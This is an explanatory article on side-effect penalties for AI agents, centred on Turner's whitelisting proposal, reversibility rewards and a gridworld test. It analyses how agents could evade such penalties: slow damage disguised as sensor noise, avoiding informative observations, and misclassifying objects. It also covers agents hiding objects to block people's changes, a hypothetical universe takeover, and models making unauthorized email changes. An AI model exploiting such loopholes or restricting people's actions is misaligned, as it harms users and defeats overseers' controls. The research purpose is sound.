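# Telling an agent which irreversible effects a task allows: whitelists, inferred preferences and future-task rewards

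## Why some tasks cannot be done without irreversible changes

An agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Nearly every task changes the world, and some of the changes are permanent. For example, a program that frees disk space deletes files, and an office assistant sends emails that nobody can unsend. An agent that refused to make any permanent change couldn't do such work, but one with no restraint might delete the wrong files because that was quicker. The agent therefore needs to know which permanent changes its task allows. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide this information, first for simulated robots in very small worlds and more recently for language models that operate office software.

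Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to make an omelette. The robot must break eggs, which can't be undone, but it must not break the vase on the counter between the mixing bowl and the stove. Next to the vase is a jar of sourdough starter, a living culture of yeast and bacteria in flour and water, which a baker may have fed every week for years. Nobody mentioned the starter to the robot. It looks a lot like old batter and is in the way, so the robot might throw it in the nearby bin.

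*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two stock examples in this field, breaking eggs and breaking a vase, because an agent would do both by default and both are irreversible, but only one is avoidable. The agent can walk around the vase by taking a little longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. The vase represents everything else that the person giving the instruction cares about and did not think to mention.

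### States, actions and rewards

Most of the research describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines it by five parts. The states are the possible conditions of the environment, such as "robot at the counter, three whole eggs, vase upright". The actions are what the robot can do. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, so with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away counts as about 0.82.

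A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for each state, and the aim of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Effects that do not change this sum have no bearing on which policy is best. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for serving an omelette and 0 for everything else, breaking the vase does not change its score.

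A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that the task does not call for. An irreversible effect is a change after which the earlier state can no longer be reached. In a cooking task, breaking the eggs is irreversible but is not a side effect, because the task calls for it. Moving the salt to another shelf is a side effect that anyone can undo, while smashing a vase is an irreversible side effect.

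Whether an effect is irreversible also depends on who would have to undo it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) simulates robot tasks with different kinds of permanent loss, including scattered grains, a burnt-out motor and a box that the robot tapes shut before filling it. It also counts an object as lost if it rolls off the table and out of the arm's reach, although a person could pick it up. For software, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) distinguishes a "write", which somebody can correct later, from a "destructive" call, which nobody can undo. It classes sending an email as destructive. Sending only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients have read it.

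### From the frame problem to side effects

An earlier form of this difficulty appeared in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to write down in formal logic what follows from an action, so that a machine could reason about its plans. They found it harder to state what an action leaves unchanged than what it changes. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number and makes a phone call. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book.

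This became known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one for an object's colour after painting and one for its position after moving. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules do not logically imply that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer can add a statement for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N statements, or close to 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties.

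A reasoner should instead assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Formalizing that default was hard because a rule with open-ended exceptions must let new facts cancel old conclusions, which classical logic does not allow. Logicians eventually found workable methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

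*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) moved the question from prediction to reward, and a footnote says the new problem "seems related" to the older one about prediction. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The designer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalize every possible disruption. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the best plan can be one that causes major damage for a tiny gain on the task.

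Both problems pair a short list of intended changes with an enormous list of things that should stay as they are, but the solution to the first does not carry over to the second. Assuming by default that the vase stays put helps a robot predict what will happen. However, a robot that correctly predicts that its elbow will hit the vase still loses no reward for hitting it, so somebody has to tell it that the vase matters. Amodei and colleagues did offer one general reason for caution, which is that side effects are probably bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want.

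Early examples of this problem involved imaginary cleaning robots, but it now arises in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 2,211 runs by eleven language models on simulated email, calendar and ticket tasks. The model made a change that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests where the model guessed instead of asking. Excluding those requests, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%, which is still worrying for a system that handles other people's email.

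### Why the ability to go back is not enough

An obvious default is to let the agent do whatever it can undo. The idea comes from research on how robots can practise without damaging themselves. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that learning algorithms usually assume an "ergodic" environment, in which every state is reachable from every other, so any mistake can eventually be undone. This assumption rarely holds in practice. A helicopter that crashes, for example, cannot return to its earlier state. They proposed allowing only policies that give the agent at least a chosen probability of getting back to its home state if it is recalled at an unpredictable moment.

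Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, turned the same intuition into a method that works with neural networks. The agent learns two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that restores the starting condition. Before each action of the first policy, the method estimates how well the second could still restore that condition afterwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the method blocks the action and the restoring policy takes over. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In a small grid with two equally rewarding goals, one of which the agent could never leave, the check kept the agent out of that goal.

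That second result shows that the method needs at least one state with maximum reward from which the agent can get back to the start. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that such a state exists and call the assumption weak, which it is for most of their robot tasks. Making an omelette violates it, because every state that contains a finished omelette also contains broken eggs. If the threshold worked as intended, the robot would stop at the first egg. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that any hard constraint against making the starting state unreachable rules out the omelette, however large the reward for it. Eysenbach and colleagues designed their method to spare people from resetting a robot between practice attempts, and this limitation is not a criticism of that use.

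Such methods can perform poorly even when the task requires no permanent change. Shaik and Venkataraman varied the size of a trap but always left a safe route to the goal. With the largest trap, agents trained with Leave no Trace and a similar method got stuck in nearly every run. When the researchers used a trap of the same shape that the agent could climb out of, none got stuck.

The softer option is a reversibility reward, an extra reward for remaining able to return to the starting state, which the agent may give up when the task is worth it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version in which the extra reward is proportional to β times the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps back to the start and β is a weight the designer picks. If there is no way back, the extra reward is zero.

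For example, suppose a served omelette is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot breaks the eggs into a bowl, then carries the bowl past a vase to the stove. Going straight through the vase instead of around it saves two steps, and leaving the burner on under a tea towel saves one more.

| Plan | Omelette served at step | Discounted task reward | Reversibility reward after the eggs |
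|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the vase, turn off the burner | 22 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Smash the vase, turn off the burner | 20 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Smash the vase, set the kitchen on fire | 19 | 0.83 | 0 |

The three plans are identical up to the last egg, so the robot collects the same reversibility reward in each until then. After that, it cannot return to the starting state, so further damage does not reduce this reward. The plan that burns down the kitchen scores highest, by 0.03. Changing β, the weight on the reversibility reward, does not help, because β multiplies the same quantity in every row. If β is large enough, standing still scores higher than cooking. At any smaller β, the plan that burns down the kitchen still scores highest.

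In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues explained how a weighted penalty should lead an agent to break eggs for an omelette but avoid breaking a vase in its path. The large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few steps saved by walking into the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works when the eggs and the vase belong to separate tasks. If they are part of the same task and the penalty depends only on whether the starting state is still reachable, breaking the eggs incurs the entire penalty, and breaking the vase as well adds nothing to it. The same paper observes that such a measure gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues made a similar point by comparing a broken egg with a kitchen fire. The agents they trained with a reversibility reward in small grid worlds took the destructive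 shortcut when the task required something irreversible.

Comparing the kitchen with its condition just before each action would penalize breaking the vase even after the eggs are broken. But breaking an egg, breaking a vase and starting a fire would still carry the same penalty, because the measure depends only on whether the change can be undone. The choice of comparison, or baseline, also matters when other people are around, since a person who eats the last slice of bread makes the starting state unreachable too.

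### Where a permission can come from

The robot therefore needs a way to distinguish between irreversible effects. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide the reward into a part specific to the task and a part about how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. Designers usually get the first part roughly right because they are thinking about the task. They are much more likely to make mistakes in the second, which has to cover everything else that could happen. Proposals for specifying this second part use a list of allowed effects, inferences about what people want, or a measure of lost options. Each identifies effects that the agent may cause without penalty or further permission, which we can call licensed effects.

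With a whitelist, somebody writes down that whole eggs may become broken eggs, and the agent forbids or penalizes other changes. In a variant that Lindner and colleagues describe, the agent asks a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. An agent that infers preferences assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so it treats an intact vase in the middle of a busy kitchen as a sign that somebody has been taking care of it. An agent that measures lost options estimates how much it could still do afterwards, without judging the value of vases or eggs themselves. Burning out the kitchen would rule out far more than using up three eggs.

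These approaches differ in how much work they leave to the designer. Krakovna and colleagues point out that asking about features and inferring preferences both require a set of features, which someone has to choose. Measuring options avoids this but requires deciding which options count.

With any of these methods, the exact scope of the permission matters. "Eggs may break" could mean three eggs or the whole carton. Moldovan and Abbeel found a formal version of this problem. They showed that no set of safe states and actions can define safety in their sense, because the same action in the same state may belong to a safe or an unsafe policy, depending, for instance, on how often the agent repeats it. The evidence that the agent keeps to the permission also matters, including whether it comes from a grid of a few dozen squares or from an environment closer to a real kitchen.

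The jar of starter may be missing from the whitelist, the inferred preferences may have no feature that represents it, and losing it may remove only a few of the options that the agent counts. A robot that treats silence as consent will throw the starter away, while one that refuses to touch anything unmentioned will keep it alive but may be unable to reach the pan behind the jar.

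## Whitelists of permitted object changes

In June 2018 Alex Turner, posting online as TurnTrout, suggested in *Worrying about the Vase* that designers allow a few kinds of change and penalize all others, since nobody could list everything a kitchen robot must not damage. Turner called this whitelisting. The penalty is subtracted from the task reward, so the robot still gets a reward of 1 for serving an omelette but loses some reward for each change that isn't on the whitelist.

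### What the list contains

Each entry on the whitelist is a transition, which is a change of an object from one class to another, such as "whole egg" to "broken egg". Listing transitions instead of safe objects or safe states of the whole kitchen keeps the list short. A kitchen with 20 objects, each in one of five possible classes, has 5²⁰ possible states, or about 95 trillion. But five classes allow only 20 transitions, since each class can change into any of the other four, and the designer only has to decide which of these are acceptable.

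A permission therefore covers one kind of change wherever it happens. "Whole egg to broken egg" applies to every egg, so a robot that broke the entire carton would not be penalized. Moving an object isn't penalized either, because a vase at the far end of the counter is still a vase. When a commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* brought up objects that an agent leaves out of reach, Turner replied that it wasn't clear whether whitelisting should penalize displacement.

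### The penalty for shifted beliefs

A robot can't observe an object's class directly, so it estimates from camera images how likely each class is. Turner's agent divides the scene into objects and keeps a probability distribution over classes for each one, for example 0.95 "vase", 0.03 "shards" and 0.02 "something else". After each action, the agent updates these probabilities and receives a penalty in proportion to how much probability has moved from one class to another through transitions that are not on the whitelist.

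Turner's post gives this rule in words. To write it as a formula, let L(a) be the probability that class a has lost since the previous step and G(b) the probability that class b has gained. Since probabilities always sum to 1, the losses and gains for an object add up to the same total, M. If one class loses and one gains, all of M moved along a single transition. If several classes lose or gain, a natural rule is to divide each loss among the gaining classes in proportion to their gains. The penalty is then

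penalty = λ × the sum, over all objects and all transitions a → b that are not on the list, of L(a) × G(b) / M

where λ is a weight that the designer chooses, and objects whose probabilities have not moved add nothing. The agent learns from the task reward minus this penalty. Because the whitelist only alters the reward, Turner points out, it works with a broad range of learning algorithms.

Suppose a robot's whitelist has only one entry, "whole egg to broken egg". If the robot breaks an egg into a bowl and then walks into a vase and breaks it on the way to the stove, only the change to the vase violates the whitelist.

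| Object | Class | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | whole egg | 0.96 | 0.02 | −0.94 |
| Egg | broken egg | 0.02 | 0.96 | +0.94 |
| Vase | vase | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Vase | shards | 0.03 | 0.93 | +0.90 |

The remaining 0.02 for each object stays with "something else". More probability moves for the egg than for the vase, but all of it follows the permitted transition, so breaking the egg incurs no penalty. For the vase, 0.90 moves along a transition that isn't on the whitelist. Suppose the shortcut through the vase adds 1 to the robot's reward. With λ at 2 the penalty is 1.8 and the robot does better to walk around, but with λ at 1 the penalty is 0.9 and the robot smashes the vase. The designer needs a λ above about 1.11 in this case, and has to choose it without knowing what shortcuts the robot will find.

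Unlike the reversibility reward, this penalty still applies to further damage after the robot has broken the eggs. Breaking a vase adds a penalty of 1.8 whether or not the eggs are already broken, breaking a second vase adds another 1.8, and a kitchen fire adds a penalty for every object that burns.

The method also penalizes unlisted changes without forbidding them. If every route to the stove damages something, the robot can still take the least damaging route and cook. Turner counts this as an advantage over methods that would do anything to avoid an unlisted effect. However, a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty. And because the penalty comes after the damage, an agent that learns by trial and error may smash several vases before it learns to avoid them. Turner says the method is not meant to make training itself safe.

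### What follows from penalizing beliefs

The penalty measures changes in the agent's beliefs, which are only a proxy for changes in the kitchen. One commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* suspected that a robot already certain its plan would smash the vase could avoid the penalty, because the break wouldn't surprise it and so might not change its beliefs. Turner answered that the penalty compares what the agent believes about the object at one time step with what it believes at the next, regardless of what it expected. A robot that expects to break the vase still believes the vase is whole at one step and broken at the next, so it incurs the full penalty of 1.8.

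The same commenter noticed that such a penalty can reward an agent for learning as little as possible. For example, the robot might take a dim shape at the back of a shelf for a vase, then turn on the light and find a lamp. Only the lighting in the kitchen has changed, but the robot has shifted a lot of probability from "vase" to "lamp", a transition that isn't on the whitelist. It would have scored better by leaving the light off. Turner had noticed this too, and attributed it to the wider problem of building agents that seek accurate information instead of tampering with the signals that determine their reward. The post offers no specific remedy.

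Uncertain recognition can also reduce the penalty for a harmful act. Suppose the list allows the robot to throw out old batter, and the robot assigns a jar of sourdough starter a probability of 0.70 of being old batter and 0.30 of being starter. If it tips the jar into the bin, it is penalized only for the 0.30, because the list doesn't permit throwing out starter. With λ at 2, the penalty is 0.6, which is less than the reward from a shortcut worth 1. If the robot had been certain that the jar held starter, the penalty would have been 2. An object's protection therefore depends on how well the robot recognizes it, and robots probably recognize unusual objects worst.

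### Sensor noise

Cameras and classifiers are noisy. A robot's confidence that an untouched vase is a vase might drift from 0.82 to 0.78 and back as the light changes, and the plain rule would penalize the robot slightly each time. To prevent this, Turner reduces the penalty according to the probability that a shift in belief was only noise.

The simplest version would multiply the penalty by 1 minus the probability that the change was noise. If a drop from 0.82 to 0.78 has a 95% chance of being noise, its penalty falls from 0.08 to 0.004. A drop from 0.95 to 0.05 is far too large to be noise, so its penalty stays close to the full 1.8.

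The correction creates a loophole, which Turner describes in the post. If an unlisted change happens slowly enough, each step looks like noise. Suppose the robot leaves the jar of starter on a warm stove, where it dries out over 45 time steps, and belief in "live starter" falls by 0.02 at each one. The total drop is 0.90, the same as for the vase. But if each small drop has a 95% chance of being noise, the total penalty is 0.09 instead of 1.8. Turner expected the problem to disappear for an advanced agent whose beliefs were reliable enough not to need the correction. For a robot with an ordinary camera, a designer could compare beliefs across longer intervals, such as an hour. That would catch the drying starter, but it would also pick up more changes made by other people.

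### Learning the list from recordings

In Turner's proposal, a supervisor shows the agent a few recordings of acceptable behaviour, and every change the agent sees in them is added to the whitelist, so nobody has to write the list by hand. A video of a cook making breakfast might add whole eggs becoming broken eggs, butter melting and a clean pan getting dirty. The vase on the counter stays intact throughout the video, so "vase to shards" is not added.

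Whoever selects the recordings decides which changes are permitted, and any mistakes in the selection end up on the whitelist. If the cook drops a glass in one of the videos and nobody edits it out, "glass to shards" goes on the list. The recordings also don't show why a change was made. The cook may have broken six eggs because six people were coming to breakfast, but the agent learns only that breaking eggs is allowed.

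Even so, recordings are a fairly easy way to show an agent which changes are allowed. Filming an ordinary breakfast is much easier than thinking of every way it could go wrong, and Turner hoped that a small training set would be enough. Turner also argued that forgetting to film something should make the agent less useful rather than more dangerous, but this depends on how the agent treats changes missing from its whitelist.

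A commenter liked the proposal and compared it with the preference in computer security for listing what is allowed, but doubted that recordings would cover enough. To tell an agent that it may paint any tile, one would have to permit red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on. Ten colours give 90 transitions, and no reasonable set of videos would show them all. The agent could generalize from the few it had seen, but an agent that controls traffic lights, having seen that it may turn a red light green, might then conclude that it may turn a green light red in the same circumstances. Turner agreed that, because of the traffic light problem, a list of classes could not be expected to generalize well here, but was unsure how much this would matter.

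### Permission in one direction

Each whitelist entry permits a change in one direction only. A recording of an egg breaking adds "whole egg to broken egg" to the list, but not the reverse. The direction makes no practical difference for eggs, but it does for plates, since a robot that may turn dirty plates into clean ones does not have permission to turn clean plates into dirty ones.

Many simpler measures of change lack this property. One such measure adds up how far every particle has moved compared with where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna objected that a measure like this penalizes an agent equally for breaking a vase and for saving one that was about to break, because the distance between "vase" and "no vase" is the same in both cases. With a directed list, the designer can permit "shards to vase" for a robot that repairs pottery and still penalize the same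 robot for breaking anything. A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* called directedness a very important property because it can separate causing irreversible effects from preventing them.

A whitelist can also block some forms of cheating. In one of Turner's examples, an agent with a can of blue spray paint has to find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal. An ordinary learner may discover that it can paint red tiles blue and walk straight there. If "red tile to blue tile" isn't on the list, the agent is penalized for each tile it paints, even though its designer may never have considered paint. As with the vase, the penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from the shorter path.

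### Chains of permitted changes

Turner's post states that the whitelist is "provably closed under transitivity". This would mean that if the list permits changes from a to b and from b to c, it also permits a change from a to c. For example, a list that allows "whole egg to beaten egg" and "beaten egg to cooked egg" should also allow "whole egg to cooked egg".

A commenter pointed out that this holds only if the agent can carry out every listed change and is indifferent to the effort involved. If the robot cracks an egg straight into a hot pan, the egg goes directly from "whole" to "cooked". That transition isn't on the list, so the robot is penalized. To avoid the penalty, it has to beat the egg in a bowl first, which takes longer and may be impossible without a whisk.

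Turner agreed that the agent can lose time or resources because of the missing entry, but had intended a point about preferences, that someone who accepts both steps should not object when the combination happens over time. The commenter also suggested fixing the whitelist by adding every transition that a chain of listed ones can reach. The result, called the transitive closure, takes little work to compute.

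This repair makes the list behave as Turner described, but its assumption about preferences seems too strong. A cook might accept "whole egg to broken egg", because omelettes require it, and "broken egg to food waste", because somebody has to clean up an egg that fell on the floor. The closure then contains "whole egg to food waste", and the robot may throw good eggs in the bin. Leaving this entry out would not help much, since the robot could break each egg and then throw it away without a penalty at either step. People accept each change for a reason, and the reason for one may not apply when the other follows it.

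### Distances instead of classes

Fixed classes are crude. If "duck egg" has its own class, a list learned from hens' eggs doesn't cover it, and the robot pays as much for cracking a duck egg as for smashing a vase. Turner sketched a second version without classes, called latent space whitelisting. A neural network that has learned from many images can represent each object as a point in a "latent space", where similar objects should lie close together. While watching the recordings, the agent stores the start and end points of every change. For a new change from z₁ to z₂, Turner suggests this measure of how far it is from anything permitted:

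dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = the minimum, over all permitted changes from s to e, of d(z₁, s) + d(z₂, e)

Here d is straight-line distance. The agent finds the permitted change whose start and end best match those of the new change, and its penalty grows with the remaining mismatch.

For example, suppose the latent space has only two dimensions, and the recordings show a hen's egg at (1, 1) becoming a broken one at (1, 5). Cracking a duck egg moves it from (1.3, 1.4) to (1.3, 5.4). Each endpoint is 0.5 from the corresponding endpoint of the permitted change, so the dissimilarity is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Smashing the vase moves it from (5, 4) to (5, 8). Each endpoint is 5 away, so the dissimilarity is 10. Cracking the duck egg is now penalized, but a tenth as much as smashing the vase.

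As written, the formula penalizes small changes too heavily. If the robot chips the vase slightly and its point moves from (5, 4) to (5, 4.1), the dissimilarity is about 9.1, nearly as much as for smashing it, because the formula measures only how much the vase differs from an egg. Turner suggests picturing permitted changes as one-way wormholes. A traveller from z₁ to z₂ can go through a wormhole or walk there directly, so the penalty should be the shorter of the two distances. The penalty is then 0.1 for the chip, 4 for the smashed vase and still 1 for the duck egg.

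The latent version also gives a partial answer about tiles. If the recordings show one tile being painted, Turner expected the penalty for other paint jobs to shrink but not disappear. Traffic lights remain a problem. A wormhole from red to green doesn't help an agent go from green to red, but the agent can also move through the latent space without a wormhole. If the network places the two colours of the same lamp close together, that distance is short and the penalty small. The same closeness between similar things that helps the agent generalize to new tile colours therefore also reduces the penalty for changing a traffic light in the forbidden direction. Turner was not sure that distances in such a space would match people's sense of which changes are alike, and he proposed the idea for investigation without testing it in the post.

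### The gridworld experiment

The test Turner reported used the version with classes. It compared two agents in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, which were boards of at most 5 × 5 squares that an agent moves around one square at a time. One was an ordinary Q-learning agent, which uses a standard method to estimate, by trial and error, how much future reward each action in each state will bring. The other was the same kind of agent with a whitelist penalty. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible, and the task reward included no penalty for breaking things on the way.

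Turner also simulated the agent's vision. The simulated classifier gave an object's true class a probability of 0.8 on average, with random variation whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At the highest setting, roughly one reading in seven would put the true class below 0.6. The agent used a Bayesian method to judge which shifts in its beliefs reflected real changes.

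At noise levels Turner calls reasonable, the whitelist agent completed all 100 levels without side effects, while the ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases. With more noise, the whitelist agent failed up to about 10 of the 100 levels but still broke almost nothing. The ordinary learner reached the goal every time. Noisy perception therefore made the whitelist agent less useful before it made it destructive, which is preferable for a safety measure.

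A hundred clean levels in a row is a decent sample. If the agent had a 3% chance of breaking something in each level, it would get through 100 levels cleanly only about 5% of the time, so its true rate on boards like these is probably below 3%. The difference from the ordinary learner is also far too large to be luck.

Part of the result was predictable. If breaking a vase lowers the reward more than walking around it does, any competent learner on a board of at most 25 squares will walk around it. The more informative finding is that the penalty still worked with a fair amount of noise. The simulation also handled the hardest part of the method, because it provided the agent with a list of the objects and, within the limits of the noise, their classes. Turner later wrote in the comments that he had "relaxed the problem by assuming a friendly ontology", meaning that the agent started with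 a suitable way to divide the world into objects and classes. A real robot would have to find the edges of the vase in a camera image, keep track of it when it went out of view, and recognize that the jar behind it was a separate object.

The experiment did not test the omelette problem, in which an agent must make one irreversible change while avoiding another beside it. The agent only had to reach a square, which doesn't require any irreversible change. The worked example with the egg and the vase shows how the penalty should handle the omelette problem, and there is no obvious reason why it would fail on a small board.

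The post says Turner was "fairly confident" that whitelisting would contribute to safety in the short and medium term, but sceptical that it would hold up for much more capable agents. The commenter who had raised the loophole about expectations objected to the short- and medium-term claim. This commenter thought nearly everything in the field was still exploratory, and would not have objected to a post that said "here's something interesting which doesn't work". Turner replied that the post had been open about where the method fails, and that imperfect results were still worth sharing. The gridworld results can't settle a disagreement about future household robots, but they provide rather little support for Turner's confidence.

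Turner soon moved away from whitelists, and gave a reason in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019). People notice a side effect when it alters their ability to get what they want, and a measure that starts from what happened to the objects misses this. Turner thought the field's many vase examples were a symptom of the wrong starting point, and admitted helping to make them popular. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues (2020) tested a method that has no list of object changes. They used large random environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to fixed rules.

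## What a whitelist does with changes it does not list

Nobody can film every acceptable change, so any whitelist will have gaps. Turner argued that an incomplete list "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". For example, if the recordings never showed anyone making toast, the robot would lose reward for toasting bread, so it would serve the omelette without toast, which is a small loss.

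Turner thought a whitelist would block some good outcomes and, he hoped, many more bad ones. He warned in his post that the lost good outcomes could add up, and that people might get stuck in a future that is tolerable but worse than it could have been. A commenter on his follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), worried that such an agent would never come up with solutions its designers hadn't foreseen. Turner considered this fairly benign as long as the agent could ask people about unlisted effects. He worried more about an intelligent agent that pursued its goal as hard as it could while avoiding the penalty, either through changes the list allows or by exploiting technicalities in how it recognizes objects. Such behaviour would be unsafe, so the original claim needs checking against harder cases than the toast example.

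### Guessing the missing entries

An agent can treat an unlisted change as forbidden, or it can guess from the listed changes whether it is allowed. If the recordings show nine of the 90 possible changes between ten tile colours, an agent that follows its list strictly is penalised for making any of the other 81. Assuming that every permitted colour change is also permitted in reverse would help with tiles, but it brings back the traffic light problem, because an agent allowed to turn a red light green would also be allowed to turn a green one red.

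It is hard to see what rule would get both cases right, because the entries have the same form, allowing an object of one colour to become an object of another. The cases differ in how drivers respond to the light, and the list contains nothing about drivers. Even the listed change, from red to green, is safe only while the crossing road has a red light.

Turner accepted that the agent might be penalized for some harmless paint jobs, so his claim about missed opportunities holds up well for an agent that never generalizes. However, such an agent needs a whitelist entry for almost everything it does, and much of the method's appeal was that a few recordings would be enough.

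### Harm that leaves an object in the same class

The agent gets no penalty for some harmful changes because no object changes class. Turner's example is passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which can erase the data but leaves the drive a hard drive. Correcting the list would not help, since a whitelist can only remove penalties and there is none here. The designer could add a class for blank drives, but the agent would then have to read the drive to classify it, and a drive with one important file missing would still look normal. Turner did not see a sensible way to represent stored information, even in a latent space.

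A robot that loses track of objects it can't see can also avoid the penalty. It could start a vase rolling, look away, and mistake the shards for a new object when it looks back. A robot also avoids most of the penalty for letting starter dry out if the drying is slow enough to pass for sensor noise.

Turner's defence was that most bad outcomes eventually affect something the agent recognizes. The agent may not need a class for pollution if it has classes for the fish and trees that pollution kills. This seems reasonable for a gas leak in a kitchen, which would eventually harm something on the robot's list of objects. It works less well for the hard drive, where the main consequence may be that somebody can't find their photographs. The agent would still classify them as a person, so it would see no change in them.

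The agent's classes may also change after the designer finishes the list. Suppose the agent sees a tiled floor as one object, and "floor to loose tiles" isn't on the list, so it loses reward for breaking up the floor. Later it comes to see the floor as 40 separate tiles. Prising up a tile doesn't change its class, so the agent can now remove the entire floor without a penalty.

Researchers call this an ontological crisis. The agent changes the categories it uses to describe the world, and it is no longer clear how its old goals apply. Turner was optimistic at first, because any sound change of categories should give the same score to the same state of the world. But he thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist would survive such a change, even if someone had worked out which new categories correspond to the old ones. One commenter did not want to assume that anyone could identify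 which part of an AI system represents its categories.

### What happens to the sourdough jar

Turner claimed an advantage in unfamiliar situations only when the objects "roughly fit in the provided ontology", meaning the agent's categories. A robot with no class for sourdough starter does not meet this condition, and the outcome depends on what it mistakes the starter for.

If the robot has to pick one of the classes it knows, the closest is probably "old batter". The list allows it to throw out old batter, so it puts the starter in the bin without a penalty. If the robot has a catch-all class called "something else", the penalty depends on how it classifies what it sees in the bin. If it recognizes the contents as food waste, the starter has gone from "something else" to "food waste", an unlisted transition, and the robot incurs the full penalty. If it still classifies the contents as "something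 else", no probability has moved between classes, so there is no penalty.

Turner hoped that a rich enough latent space would also detect unknown objects and changes to them, but said this would need testing. One difficulty is that starter resembles old batter, which the agent is allowed to throw out. Suppose old batter is at (2, 1) in the latent space, starter at (2.2, 1) and food waste at (2, 6). Throwing out the starter moves it about 5 units. But the permitted change from batter to waste starts only 0.2 away and ends at the same point, so the penalty is 0.2, compared with 4 for smashing the vase under the same rule.

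Another commenter suggested a separate category for things that the agent may handle but must leave in working order, such as a book. The commenter also proposed machine-readable tags, similar to medical alert tags, for objects whose function isn't obvious. A "live culture" tag would probably save the starter if the baker thought to attach one. Turner was wary of adding parts to the method, and thought an agent might infer the wrong function for a new object. He summarized his simpler aim as "avoid doing unknown things to unknown objects". That rule would protect the starter and still let the robot slide the jar aside to reach the pan, because moving things carries no penalty. Neither version of the whitelist reliably produces this behaviour.

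### Stopping other people's changes

The plain penalty also applies to unlisted changes that people make, because it depends on how the robot's beliefs about an object have shifted, regardless of who caused the shift. Suppose the baker stirs the starter into some dough, and "starter to dough" isn't on the list. With λ at 2, the robot loses up to 2. If it would lose only 0.05, for the time taken, by hiding the jar the night before, it does better by hiding it.

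Turner called an agent clingy if it prevents other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects, and said that whitelist agents were clingy. If the penalty is large compared with the task reward, the easiest plan may be to put all the relevant objects into protected stasis before doing the task. He saw one advantage in that such an agent should have no incentive to take people apart for their atoms.

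An obvious fix is to penalize the agent only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. Turner's post mentions a version with quotas, which exempts each unlisted transition up to the number of times it would have occurred anyway. This would still penalize the agent for changes people make in response to its actions, such as when a guest smells the robot's omelette and opens a bottle of wine to go with it.

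Turner did not know where an agent's responsibility should end. In his example, someone might light a forest fire, persuade another person to light it, or start a long chain of events that happens to end in a fire. A person who knew all the consequences in advance could hardly deny responsibility for any of them. He called the problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures" and did not think it was limited to whitelists.

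Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considered clinginess the proposal's most damning failure. Demski argued in the comments that a safeguard should not misalign an aligned agent, one that already wants what people want. Whitelisting fails this test badly because it creates an agent that tries to reduce the impact of everything in the universe, not only its own. At the extreme, Demski thought, the agent might want to take over as much of the universe as it could reach to install impact-reducing measures everywhere.

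Turner's post had compared safeguards such as whitelists and off-switches to a seatbelt, which is worth having even though it can't make a bad design good. The comparison doesn't answer Demski's objection, because a whitelist penalty can change what the robot does, while a seatbelt doesn't affect where the car goes. With the penalty added, a robot that would otherwise have let the baker bake would start hiding the starter.

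In reply, Turner agreed that clinginess was the interesting problem, but said this had not been apparent when he started because there was little literature on it. He later traced the problem to a mistaken assumption. He argued that whitelisting comes close to what people want at any level of capability when there are no other agents in the environment, but that when other people are present, it fails to count restricting their freedom as a side effect. This diagnosis seems right, but it does little to defend whitelisting, because a household robot nearly always has people around.

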